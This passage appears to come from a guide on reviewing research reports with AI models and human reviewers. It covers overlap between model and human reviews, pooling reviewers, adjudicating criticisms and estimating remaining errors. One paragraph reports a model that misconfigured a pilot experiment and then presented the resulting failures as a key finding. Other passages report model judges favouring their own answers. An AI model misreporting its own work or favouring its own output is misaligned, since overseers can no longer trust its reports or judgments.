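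The format of the reviews may explain part of this advantage. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews had no limit and averaged about nine. A limit gives reviewers a reason to leave out minor problems such as typos. The models also had to attach quotations to every criticism, which human reviewers don't normally do. An editor can apply both rules to human or model reviewers.

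The ratings were uncertain. When a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time. An adjudicator will therefore probably find it harder to decide whether an objection matters than whether it is correct.

### When a criticism has no match

Kim and colleagues also counted how often different reviewers made the same criticism. No human reviewer had made 26% of the models' criticisms, and the scientists rated 81.8% of those correct. So roughly a fifth of the models' criticisms were correct ones that the human reviewers had missed. A single model raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and all three together raised 46.3%. Even among the human criticisms that the scientists rated highly on every measure, the three models together raised only 59.2%.

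A criticism counted as correct if the issue it raised existed in the paper, so these figures may include criticisms about missing details or analyses that someone would have liked to see, as well as false statements. People may also have noticed some of the issues they didn't raise and decided to leave them out. The scientists rated 57.6% of the correct unmatched criticisms highly significant, compared with 63.5% of the correct matched ones, so some of the unmatched ones may have been points that a busy reviewer would skip.

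The definition of a match was also strict, since two criticisms had to make the same complaint about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer of the four-day-week report objected that the 40 firms had volunteered and another that 40 firms were too few, the two criticisms would not match. When Kim and colleagues counted any criticism of the same part, the three models covered 83.0% of the human criticisms instead of 46.3%. GPT-5.4 did the matching and agreed with people on 92.7% of 164 test pairs. The published percentages are corrected for its mistakes.

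Human reviewers normally overlap little with each other too. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, about the same share as a single model did. The models overlapped more with one another, which matters when choosing a panel. In general, a long list of unmatched criticisms shows that two reviewers looked at different things, but someone still has to check each criticism to learn how many errors either reviewer found.

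Newer models did not clearly raise more of the criticisms that people made. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, with a model in place of the scientists, and ran twelve models on 78 of the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of the best human criticisms, about the same as Opus 4.5 (38.4%). GPT-5.4 raised 26.6%, fewer than GPT-5.2 (32.3%), though its criticisms were more reliable. When GPT-5.4 could make fifteen criticisms instead of five, its share rose to 42.3% and its precision stayed at about 95%. A low limit may therefore explain some of the criticisms that models appear to miss. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

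### Errors in papers that people had already reviewed

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that could be confirmed or ruled out, such as a wrong calculation or a table that contradicts the text. Their checker used GPT-5 twice, once to find possible mistakes and once to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and a journal.

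The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers then examined all 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 3.9 of the mistakes reported in the average paper would be real. It may not hold exactly, because the researchers drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake. The researchers who confirmed the mistakes had also built the checker.

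Most of the mistakes were minor. In a more serious one, a paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool and apparently detected the error from its training data. A human reviewer could have caught it by looking up the dataset.

These results show that a model can find many mistakes that remained after human review, but they don't prove that the reviewers missed them all. Reviewers may have pointed out some that the authors never fixed, and the authors may have introduced others while revising.

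The checker caught only 60.0% of the 90 errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five papers. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worse on statements in the text (55.9%), which make up most of a research report. It was also less reliable at judging importance than at finding mistakes. People considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, but the checker had marked only 62 of those as serious, so a person who read only the mistakes it marked as serious would have missed the other 24. People considered another 14 of the mistakes it marked as serious to be minor.

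Human checkers also make mistakes on this kind of work. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study by Inbar and Tannenbaum (2026) in which an AI agent and a human audit checked the same 340 statistical claims. They agreed on 86%, and a further check of the 48 or so disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human audit. If the researchers had treated the human audit as the answer key, they would have counted some of the agent's correct verdicts as mistakes.

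According to Kim and colleagues, AAAI-26, a major AI conference, used AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. A model can read far more papers than the available human reviewers could, but the number of reviews is not evidence of how many errors they found. Comparing a model's recommendations with the organisers' decisions wouldn't measure that either, because those decisions can vary by committee. In two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, separate committees reviewed the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

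### Code, arguments and field conventions

The clearest evidence of which errors people and language models each miss comes from 72 student projects at the University of Michigan. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) compared reviews by fellow students with reviews by four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The projects used statistical models to infer something hidden, such as the true number of infections, from incomplete data. About five students reviewed each project, and the course instructor checked and combined their comments.

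The agents were especially good at finding code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. One project treated the number of people currently infected as if it were the number of new cases. All four agents found the mistake, and the students did not, though one comment suggested a problem with that part of the model. The agents also caught data loaded in reverse order and stock prices analysed as if there were 365 trading days in a year instead of about 252. The students had the code too, but human reviewers rarely read and run all of it, so the agents' advantage may come as much from thoroughness as from skill.

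All four agents missed 271 of the issues that people raised. Claude sorted them into five groups:

| Kind of issue | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 29% | The conclusions did not follow from the evidence |
| Interpretation of results | 28% | A flat curve meant that the data could not determine a value, not that the search for it had failed |
| Presentation | 22% | The time axis of a graph ran backwards |
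| How to improve the model | 15% | Several waves of an epidemic called for a more detailed model |
| Knowledge of the field or data | 6% | Share prices had not been adjusted for stock splits |

More than half of these issues concerned what the results meant or whether the argument held together. This need not conflict with the trial by Baxt and colleagues, in which most people missed an unsupported conclusion, because a group can catch an error that most of its members miss. That trial measured reviewers individually, while Lee and colleagues used the combined comments of several students and an instructor. It is therefore sensible not to trust a single person or model to notice fault (b) without a specific instruction to compare the conclusion with the evidence.

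The agents' instructions affected which issues they found more than how many of the issues raised by people they also raised. All four agents raised between 32% and 36% of the human issues, and the differences were not significant. One agent, which had a checklist based partly on the course's teaching, objected to a missing comparison with a simpler model in about 13 of the 16 projects from one term. The agent without a checklist never made that objection, but it was the only one to discover that one group had changed its model without rebuilding it, so the "new" results almost certainly came from the old version.

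In the tests described earlier, a list of error types greatly improved detection, but the list named the same types of error that the researchers had planted. Real errors may not be on anyone's list, so it is worth leaving one review open-ended.

Lee and colleagues' results also have limits. A model decided which criticisms matched, and when the researchers examined its matches, they considered 75% clearly right, 7.4% wrong, and the rest debatable. They verified selected cases in detail, but not every problem the agents reported. An agent can also find a real problem but propose a bad correction. In one project, all four agents found a coding error involving loss of immunity, but one proposed a fix that would have introduced another mistake.

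The scientists in Kim's study described similar strengths and weaknesses. Of 132 comments praising the models, 45 were about statistics and methods and 28 were about inspecting code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared the equations in a paper with the paper's code, and admitted that he or she rarely does this because it takes too long.

The 260 comments on weaknesses fell into 16 groups. The five largest were:

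- **Ignoring the conventions of a field (54 comments).** GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to repeat its analysis. The information was indeed missing, but research teams at CERN normally keep it internal.
- **Asking for too much (46).** The models treated small issues as serious or demanded work outside the paper's scope.
- **Claiming that something was missing when it was there (37).** Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-pollution paper had not corrected a known bias. The paper described the correction over eight lines, with an equation.
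- **Repeating one another (28).** The three models often made overlapping criticisms of the same paper.
- **Being vague or long-winded (24).** Some reviews never arrived at a change that the authors could make.

Kim and colleagues attribute the third weakness to how an agent handles long material. When the agent runs out of room, it summarises what it has read and can lose details. A long report with many sources creates the same risk. A claim that a report never mentions something is easy to check by searching the text.

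When a model ignores a field's conventions, the mistake is harder to correct because the criticism is factually true. For example, a model might criticize the four-day-week report for omitting the firms' payroll records. But few studies of companies publish such records, and asking for them wouldn't help anyone decide whether output rose. Someone unfamiliar with the field may spend a day on a request that a person who knows it can dismiss in seconds.

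*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports a smaller difference in reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. Models more often complained about missing comparisons with other methods, while people more often raised concerns about the cost of running a method. Practical costs are also easy to overlook in a report. For example, an employer reading about a four-day week would want to know what it costs to keep a customer desk open on Fridays.

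### Dividing the work

These results suggest that models should search and compare, while people decide what matters. The table shows this division of work for the main kinds of error in a research report.

| Kind of error | Who should look first | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals, or figures that disagree | A model that can run calculations | Confirm the flagged ones |
| A citation that doesn't support its claim, as in (a) | A model that opens every cited source and copies out the relevant sentence | Read the source for each flagged claim and for every claim that the conclusion depends on |
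| A conclusion broader than its evidence, as in (b) | A person and a model, separately | Decide how far the conclusion has to be narrowed |
| Missing contrary evidence, as in (c) | A specialist who lists the studies that ought to exist, and a model that searches for them | Judge whether anything found changes the conclusion |
| An argument that doesn't answer the question | A person | Read the report from start to finish before seeing any list of errors |

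The sick-leave figure in (d) belongs with the citations, because whoever opens the source can settle the matter.

The evidence is strongest for the first two kinds of error. Models have repeatedly found wrong numbers in human-written papers, and the experiment by Huang and colleagues on AI-written reports supports having a model investigate a claim and a specialist rule on the result. The case for dividing the work on (c) rests mostly on reasoning. A specialist may know that a trial exists and a model can search more widely, but none of these studies counted the contrary evidence that reviewers missed.

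If the only human reviewer available doesn't know the field, the model can still check numbers and sources, but nobody will be able to tell a real gap in the report from a normal convention in the field. It is then safer to act only on criticisms that can be settled by checking a document, and to ask a specialist about the rest if the decision is important.

### How far results on papers carry over to reports

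Every study of papers and projects in this comparison used human-written work, but some of their findings should apply to any long document. People get tired and skip details whoever wrote the text, and a model can lose track of a passage in an AI-written report as easily as in a paper.

The models' success with code is less likely to carry over to research reports. The student projects came with all their data and programs, and most of the Nature-family papers came with some code, but research reports usually come with neither data nor code. The nearest equivalent is their sources, which give a model a similar advantage only if it opens them. In the tests of adversarial review, models were much worse at finding citation errors than numerical errors.

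People may also do worse on AI-written reports than on papers. A reviewer of a paper can often trust that the authors ran the experiment they describe, but a deep research system may cite a source for a precise figure that isn't in it. A reviewer used to papers could spend the whole review on the reasoning without suspecting that a number was invented. The specialists in Huang's experiment accepted many false claims even though they had been told to judge individual claims.

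A model that resembles the one that wrote a report may miss its errors, because both may have learned the same false claim or accept the same weak argument. Reviews of human-written papers can't show how often this happens.

The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how reviewers will do on a particular report. The kinds of mistake each reviewer catches are more useful, though these too may change as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed many problems of interpretation in the student projects, but a newer model might not. Lee and colleagues expect the boundary between what models and people catch to move. An organisation that checks reports regularly could record which reviewer first raised each confirmed error, and change the division of work when the record no longer supports it.

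## Combining reviewers, settling disputes and deciding when to stop

When several reviewers have worked on a report, their criticisms overlap, and some conflict or are wrong. Someone has to decide which criticisms to accept and whether the report needs another round of review. Extra reviewers add to this work, so they should be people or models likely to find problems the others missed.

### When a second reviewer helps

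Pooling the findings of different systems may catch more errors than running the same model again. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. Repeat runs of the general-purpose models found no further errors. Pooling different systems, by keeping every error that at least one found, raised the total to 93. Pooling also helped in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, where OpenAIReview reached a pooled recall of 83.3%.

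A reviewer's individual score is a poor guide to how much it adds as a second reviewer. Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, but it added more to the best model's results than any other system. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

Pooling reviewers' findings also pools their false alarms. In the earlier example of a 200-claim report, one reviewer found 14 of the 20 errors and raised 18 false alarms. An equally good second reviewer, working independently, would bring the totals to about 18 errors and 34 false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the eleven systems in the published results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, so anyone who used them all would have to read about 364 comments per paper.

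Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is much less encouraging about panels of models. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged sets of 1,000 short items. In the main set, they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models tended to get the same items wrong, which Kohli measured with a formula from survey sampling:

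*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges, and *φ* is the average correlation between their mistakes (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n*<sub>eff</sub> is 2.18, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

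Both results can hold because finding errors is a different task from voting on them. If only one of nine reviewers opens the survey behind (a) in the invented four-day-week report and spots the error, pooling keeps that finding but a majority vote discards it. Three independent reviewers who each recognise half of the errors would find 87.5% of them by pooling (1 − 0.5³) and 50% by majority vote.

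Litvak's systems were not independent either. Independent systems with the same individual scores would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them. Two independent reviewers that each missed 29% of the errors, as GPT-5.5 did, would catch about 92 (1 − 0.29² ≈ 0.92), nearly as many as all of Litvak's systems caught together. These results favor pooling reviewers to find errors and settling disagreements with evidence instead of a vote.

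Kohli warns that the correlation may differ on open-ended work. Shared mistakes also don't always make voting useless. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports that 21 judging set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Mistakes were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), which is a reason to choose a second model from a different company. But Kohli found a much smaller difference between the two, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest.

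Choosing a second AI reviewer from a different company is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee independence. Giving the second reviewer a different job, such as opening sources while the first reads the text, or using a person instead is probably safer. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set.

### Finding what is missing

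The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a reader needs to judge the study. In one paper, the deletions included the details of preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and a statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak connects the result to an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given the original document.

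A list of what the document should contain would help with this kind of omission. For a research report, the list might include where the system searched, what dates the search covered and what kinds of evidence it left out.

The missing trial in (c) needs a different approach because it is outside the report. Stating the rival case is the most direct method because it includes a search for contrary evidence. A pre-mortem or a devil's advocate can also prompt that search.

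### Settling the criticisms

1. Merge criticisms that make the same objection to the same passage.
2. Rank the rest by how much the conclusion would change if they were right.
3. Return any criticism that lacks a passage or evidence to the reviewer who made it.
4. Have someone who neither wrote the report nor made the criticism decide whether it is right.
5. Record the outcome as conceded (the text has to change), answered (the evidence supports the text), partly answered (some of the objection holds) or dropped (nobody can check it, or it no longer matters).
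6. Recheck every changed passage, along with any other passage that repeats it or depends on it.

A program that merges by comparing words can easily get it wrong. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of deciding whether two AI-written biological hypotheses describe the same mechanism. One test replaced only the event that starts the mechanism. Comparing shared words never detected the change, and a standard numerical measure of similarity in meaning detected it in 8% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it in 38% of pairs without written criteria, 83% with them, and 96% when the criteria required a step-by-step comparison.

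Two criticisms of (b) could share most of their words and still need separate answers. For example, one could be that the 40 firms volunteered, and the other that they had no comparison group. A model that merges criticisms should compare the passage, the alleged fault and the evidence one at a time.

The number of models that raised a criticism helps decide what to read first, but it shouldn't decide the ruling. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of those items were ambiguous even to people, so the 9.1% may overstate how often unanimous models are wrong about a plain fact.

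*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops a strict version of step 4 for mathematics problems whose full solutions people may be unable to check. A critic has to allege one specific error and supply something that demonstrates it, such as a counterexample. A panel of models not involved in the dispute then votes to uphold or reject the criticism. A unanimous vote is final. If the vote is split, people read the disputed claim, the evidence and the debate, then either decide the dispute or leave it unresolved, without having to certify the whole solution.

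Marro and colleagues used the method to rank eight models, and the rankings were stable and agreed well with other measures of ability. These results only indirectly support the accuracy of the individual rulings. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a single counterexample can refute a statement.

Some criticisms of a research report are just as easy to settle. Reading the survey's wording settles (a), and reading the trial settles whether (c) is an omission. No single document shows how far results from 40 volunteer firms apply to other employers, so someone who knows the field should rule on (b). A person should also rule on any criticism that could overturn the conclusion, even if a panel of models is unanimous.

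The outcomes in step 5 resemble those Byun and colleagues used to describe a model's responses to criticism. In their system, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed hypotheses and another criticised them. The proposer conceded 61% of 332 criticisms, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%. Models often give way to objections, so the high concession rate doesn't show that the critic was usually right. Every concession therefore needs evidence on the record, as every answer does.

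Step 6 is necessary because a correction can introduce new errors. An editor who fixes "output per worker rose 20%" in the body also has to check for the figure in the summary and in any calculation that uses it.

### Why a model should not judge its own work alone

The cheapest arrangement is to have the model that wrote the report criticise it, rule on the criticisms and make the corrections. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues studied whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Byun and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that such self-correction can fail to improve the reasoning. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but more recent results also give reasons for caution.

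Byun and colleagues ran their system repeatedly from the same starting hypotheses, with no rounds of criticism, one round, or up to five. They compared the final hypotheses across runs and subtracted the differences that appeared when they repeated a run unchanged. The first round of criticism added 34.5 percentage points to the share of hypotheses that changed mechanism. Allowing up to five rounds instead of one added only 1.3 points.

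The first round also made the results less repeatable. Without criticism, repeat runs always ended with the same mechanisms. With one round, they ended with different mechanisms in 58% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the research problem. Nobody yet knows which hypotheses are true, so the experiment shows that the results changed but not whether they improved. It also covered only four problems. Still, a model that rewrites a conclusion after criticising itself may just have moved to another plausible one.

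A model can also misread the results of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI normally do. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A follow-up that November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

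Models also tend to favour their own answers when they judge them against others, which researchers call self-preference. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the bias is

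bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A model's bias is the number of places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If it ranks the answer second and the others average fourth, the bias is 2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the author's name doesn't protect against it.

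*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. More capable models were often no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so. Asking the judge to compare the answers on separate qualities, instead of giving one overall preference, cut the bias by 31.5% on average. This is an easy change to make to a reviewer's instructions, but it leaves most of the bias in place.

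Some of what researchers have measured as self-preference may be ordinary uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a baseline that accounts for how well each judge can evaluate the answers. With this baseline, the apparent self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B on a set of mathematics problems fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, and for 5 of 11 models it fell to zero or below. But on multiple-choice questions, most models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

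A model may miss errors in its own report because it favours familiar writing, or because whatever led it to write a false claim also leads it to accept the claim. The cause makes little difference to someone checking the report. Starting a new conversation removes the writer's notes but doesn't change what the model learned in training. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result from their research agents. They have found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but they estimate that checking everything would take months. So it is reasonable to let the writing model reread its report for slips, provided that a different model or a person settles disputes.

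### Estimating how many errors remain

A long list of corrections may mean that the reviewers were thorough or that the report had many mistakes. Two simple calculations can help tell which. Both should use only errors that an adjudicator has confirmed, since false alarms would distort the results.

The first uses planted errors. Someone inserts 20 known errors into a copy of the report, and the reviewers, who don't know which they are, catch 14 of them. The reviewers also find 21 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught 70% of both:

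estimated real errors = 21 / (14 / 20) = 30

So about 9 real errors remain. The estimate is rough because 20 planted errors are a small sample. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 might have a true recall from about 48% to 86%, which would leave between 3 and 23 errors.

The estimate of remaining errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that the models caught almost all of them, and a reviewer who relied on them would conclude that hardly any real errors remained. Mixing kinds of error can also make the estimate too low. The table divides the 20 planted errors and the 21 real ones into two kinds.

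| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors caught | Real errors confirmed | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Citations | 10 | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 21 | 34 |

This calculation gives 13 remaining real errors instead of 9, because most of the real errors are of a kind the reviewers often miss.

Litvak considers using detection rates to estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers. If systems catch a tenth of the errors of one kind, there are probably ten times as many as they report. This calculation may fail completely for omissions, because if systems catch none of them, no multiplier can recover the true number. A report in which reviewers found no omissions might therefore have none or several.

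The second calculation needs no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same report separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors (6 of 12). If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 10 on the second list are half of the total:

estimated errors = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

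The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently, so that the second is no more likely to find an error the first found than one the first missed. Two language models will often break this assumption. Suppose the report really has 30 errors. Independent reviewers who found 12 and 10 of them would share about 4. If they share 6 because they notice the same obvious mistakes, the formula estimates 20 errors in total. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so the estimate implies that 4 remain, although 14 actually remain. An overlap of 6 requires a correlation of only about 0.29 between the errors they catch, lower than the average correlation Kohli found between the mistakes of model judges.

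The estimate covers only the kinds of error that the reviewers might have found. If the report also lacks three important studies and neither reviewer looks for missing evidence, all three numbers in the formula stay the same.

The formula will also give far too high a total if one reviewer checks numbers and the other checks arguments, because their lists will hardly overlap. Dividing the work this way is best for finding errors but makes the estimate unreliable. A team that wants to find more errors and still get a usable estimate can have two reviewers check one shared set of claims in the same way, then divide the rest of the work.

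In most reviews, either result is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 9 remaining errors is a good reason to continue, but errors may remain even when the estimate is zero, so a zero is only a weak reason to stop.

### Correcting the invented report

The table lists the merged criticisms of the four-day-week report in order of their effect on the conclusion. We assume here that the trial in (c) lasted six months.

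| Criticism | Ruling and evidence | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) The report leaves out a controlled trial that found no effect | Correct: a search found the trial | Conceded | Describe the trial in the findings and the conclusion |
| (b) Results from 40 volunteer firms, with no comparison group, can't support a conclusion about the economy | Correct: the source describes how the firms joined | Conceded | Remove the claim about the economy |
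| (a) The survey did not measure output | Correct: 20% is the share of staff who said that their output had improved | Conceded | Rewrite the sentence to match the survey |
| The trial proves that a four-day week never raises productivity | Too strong: the trial counts against the report's conclusion, but it covered six months | Partly answered | State how long the trial lasted |
| (d) A two-thirds fall in sick leave is implausible | Wrong: the source gives this figure for the same firms and period | Answered | None |
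| Any advantage might disappear if every firm adopted a four-day week | Unresolved, but the report no longer makes a claim about every firm | Dropped | None |
| The methodology could be more rigorous | Nobody can check this | Dropped | None |

The original report concluded that a four-day week raises productivity. The revised conclusion might read:

> The evidence does not establish that a four-day week raises productivity. In one survey, 20% of staff said their output had improved, but the survey did not measure output. At 40 firms that volunteered for a shorter week, sick leave fell by two thirds. These firms had no comparison group, so the shorter week may not have caused the fall. A six-month controlled trial found no effect on productivity.

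This version doesn't claim that the four-day week fails, because one six-month trial isn't enough to support that conclusion either. An editor who had just discovered the trial might overcorrect by reversing the original conclusion.

The new sentences need the same checks as the old ones. Someone other than the editor should read the trial and confirm its length, what it measured and what "no effect" meant. If the trial was too small to detect a modest improvement, the conclusion should mention that too. The report's title and summary also have to change if they still include the claim of higher productivity.

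### When to stop

The team should choose its stopping rule before the review starts, when nobody is tired or attached to the corrections, and base it on how serious a mistake would be. The following rules are practical judgements based on the evidence about each method, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

For a low-stakes report, such as background reading, one round is usually enough. The reviewers can stop when:

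- someone has compared every claim that the conclusion depends on with its source;
- one reviewer has read the whole text with a list of error types;
- someone has searched for evidence against the conclusion;
- the adjudicator has settled the criticisms, and someone has rechecked the changed passages.

If a confirmed error changes the conclusion, the report should have a second round of review even when the stakes are low, because errors tend to cluster and reviewers haven't yet checked the revised conclusion. The four-day-week report would need one for this reason.

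A report that will guide a law, a medical decision or a large investment needs a stricter rule. Reviewers should check every claim, and at least one person who knows the field should read the report without seeing the models' criticisms first. Two people or models should search separately for missing evidence. The team can then stop when:

- no unresolved criticism could change the conclusion;
- the latest round found no new error or outside evidence that affects the conclusion;
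- a fresh random sample of 60 claims contains no errors, which gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the report's claims are wrong;
- the estimated number of remaining errors is acceptable even if the true number is two or three times higher.

The second condition includes new evidence because a rule that only counts changed verdicts can end the review too early. VerifyAgent's rule can do this when a search adds a new claim without altering the old ones. The random sample is useful because it doesn't depend on what earlier reviewers noticed. Its value still depends on the person checking it, who should open the sources instead of relying on the earlier verdicts.

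Another round should also differ from the last. Litvak's repeat runs found nothing new, and most of the change Byun and colleagues measured came from the first round of criticism. If the previous round focused on the text, the next might search for missing studies or bring in a specialist. When repeating the same prompt produces no new criticisms, the report may still have problems that the prompt doesn't catch.

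A report that passes this review has withstood only the criticisms that its reviewers could make with the time and sources they had. Marro and colleagues define a correct answer in their system as one against which no critic has produced a valid objection, so stronger critics might still find an error in it.

If the deadline arrives before the team has met its stopping rule, the report can still go out with a list of unchecked claims and unresolved disputes. If one of those disputes could reverse the conclusion, the report should present the question as unsettled.
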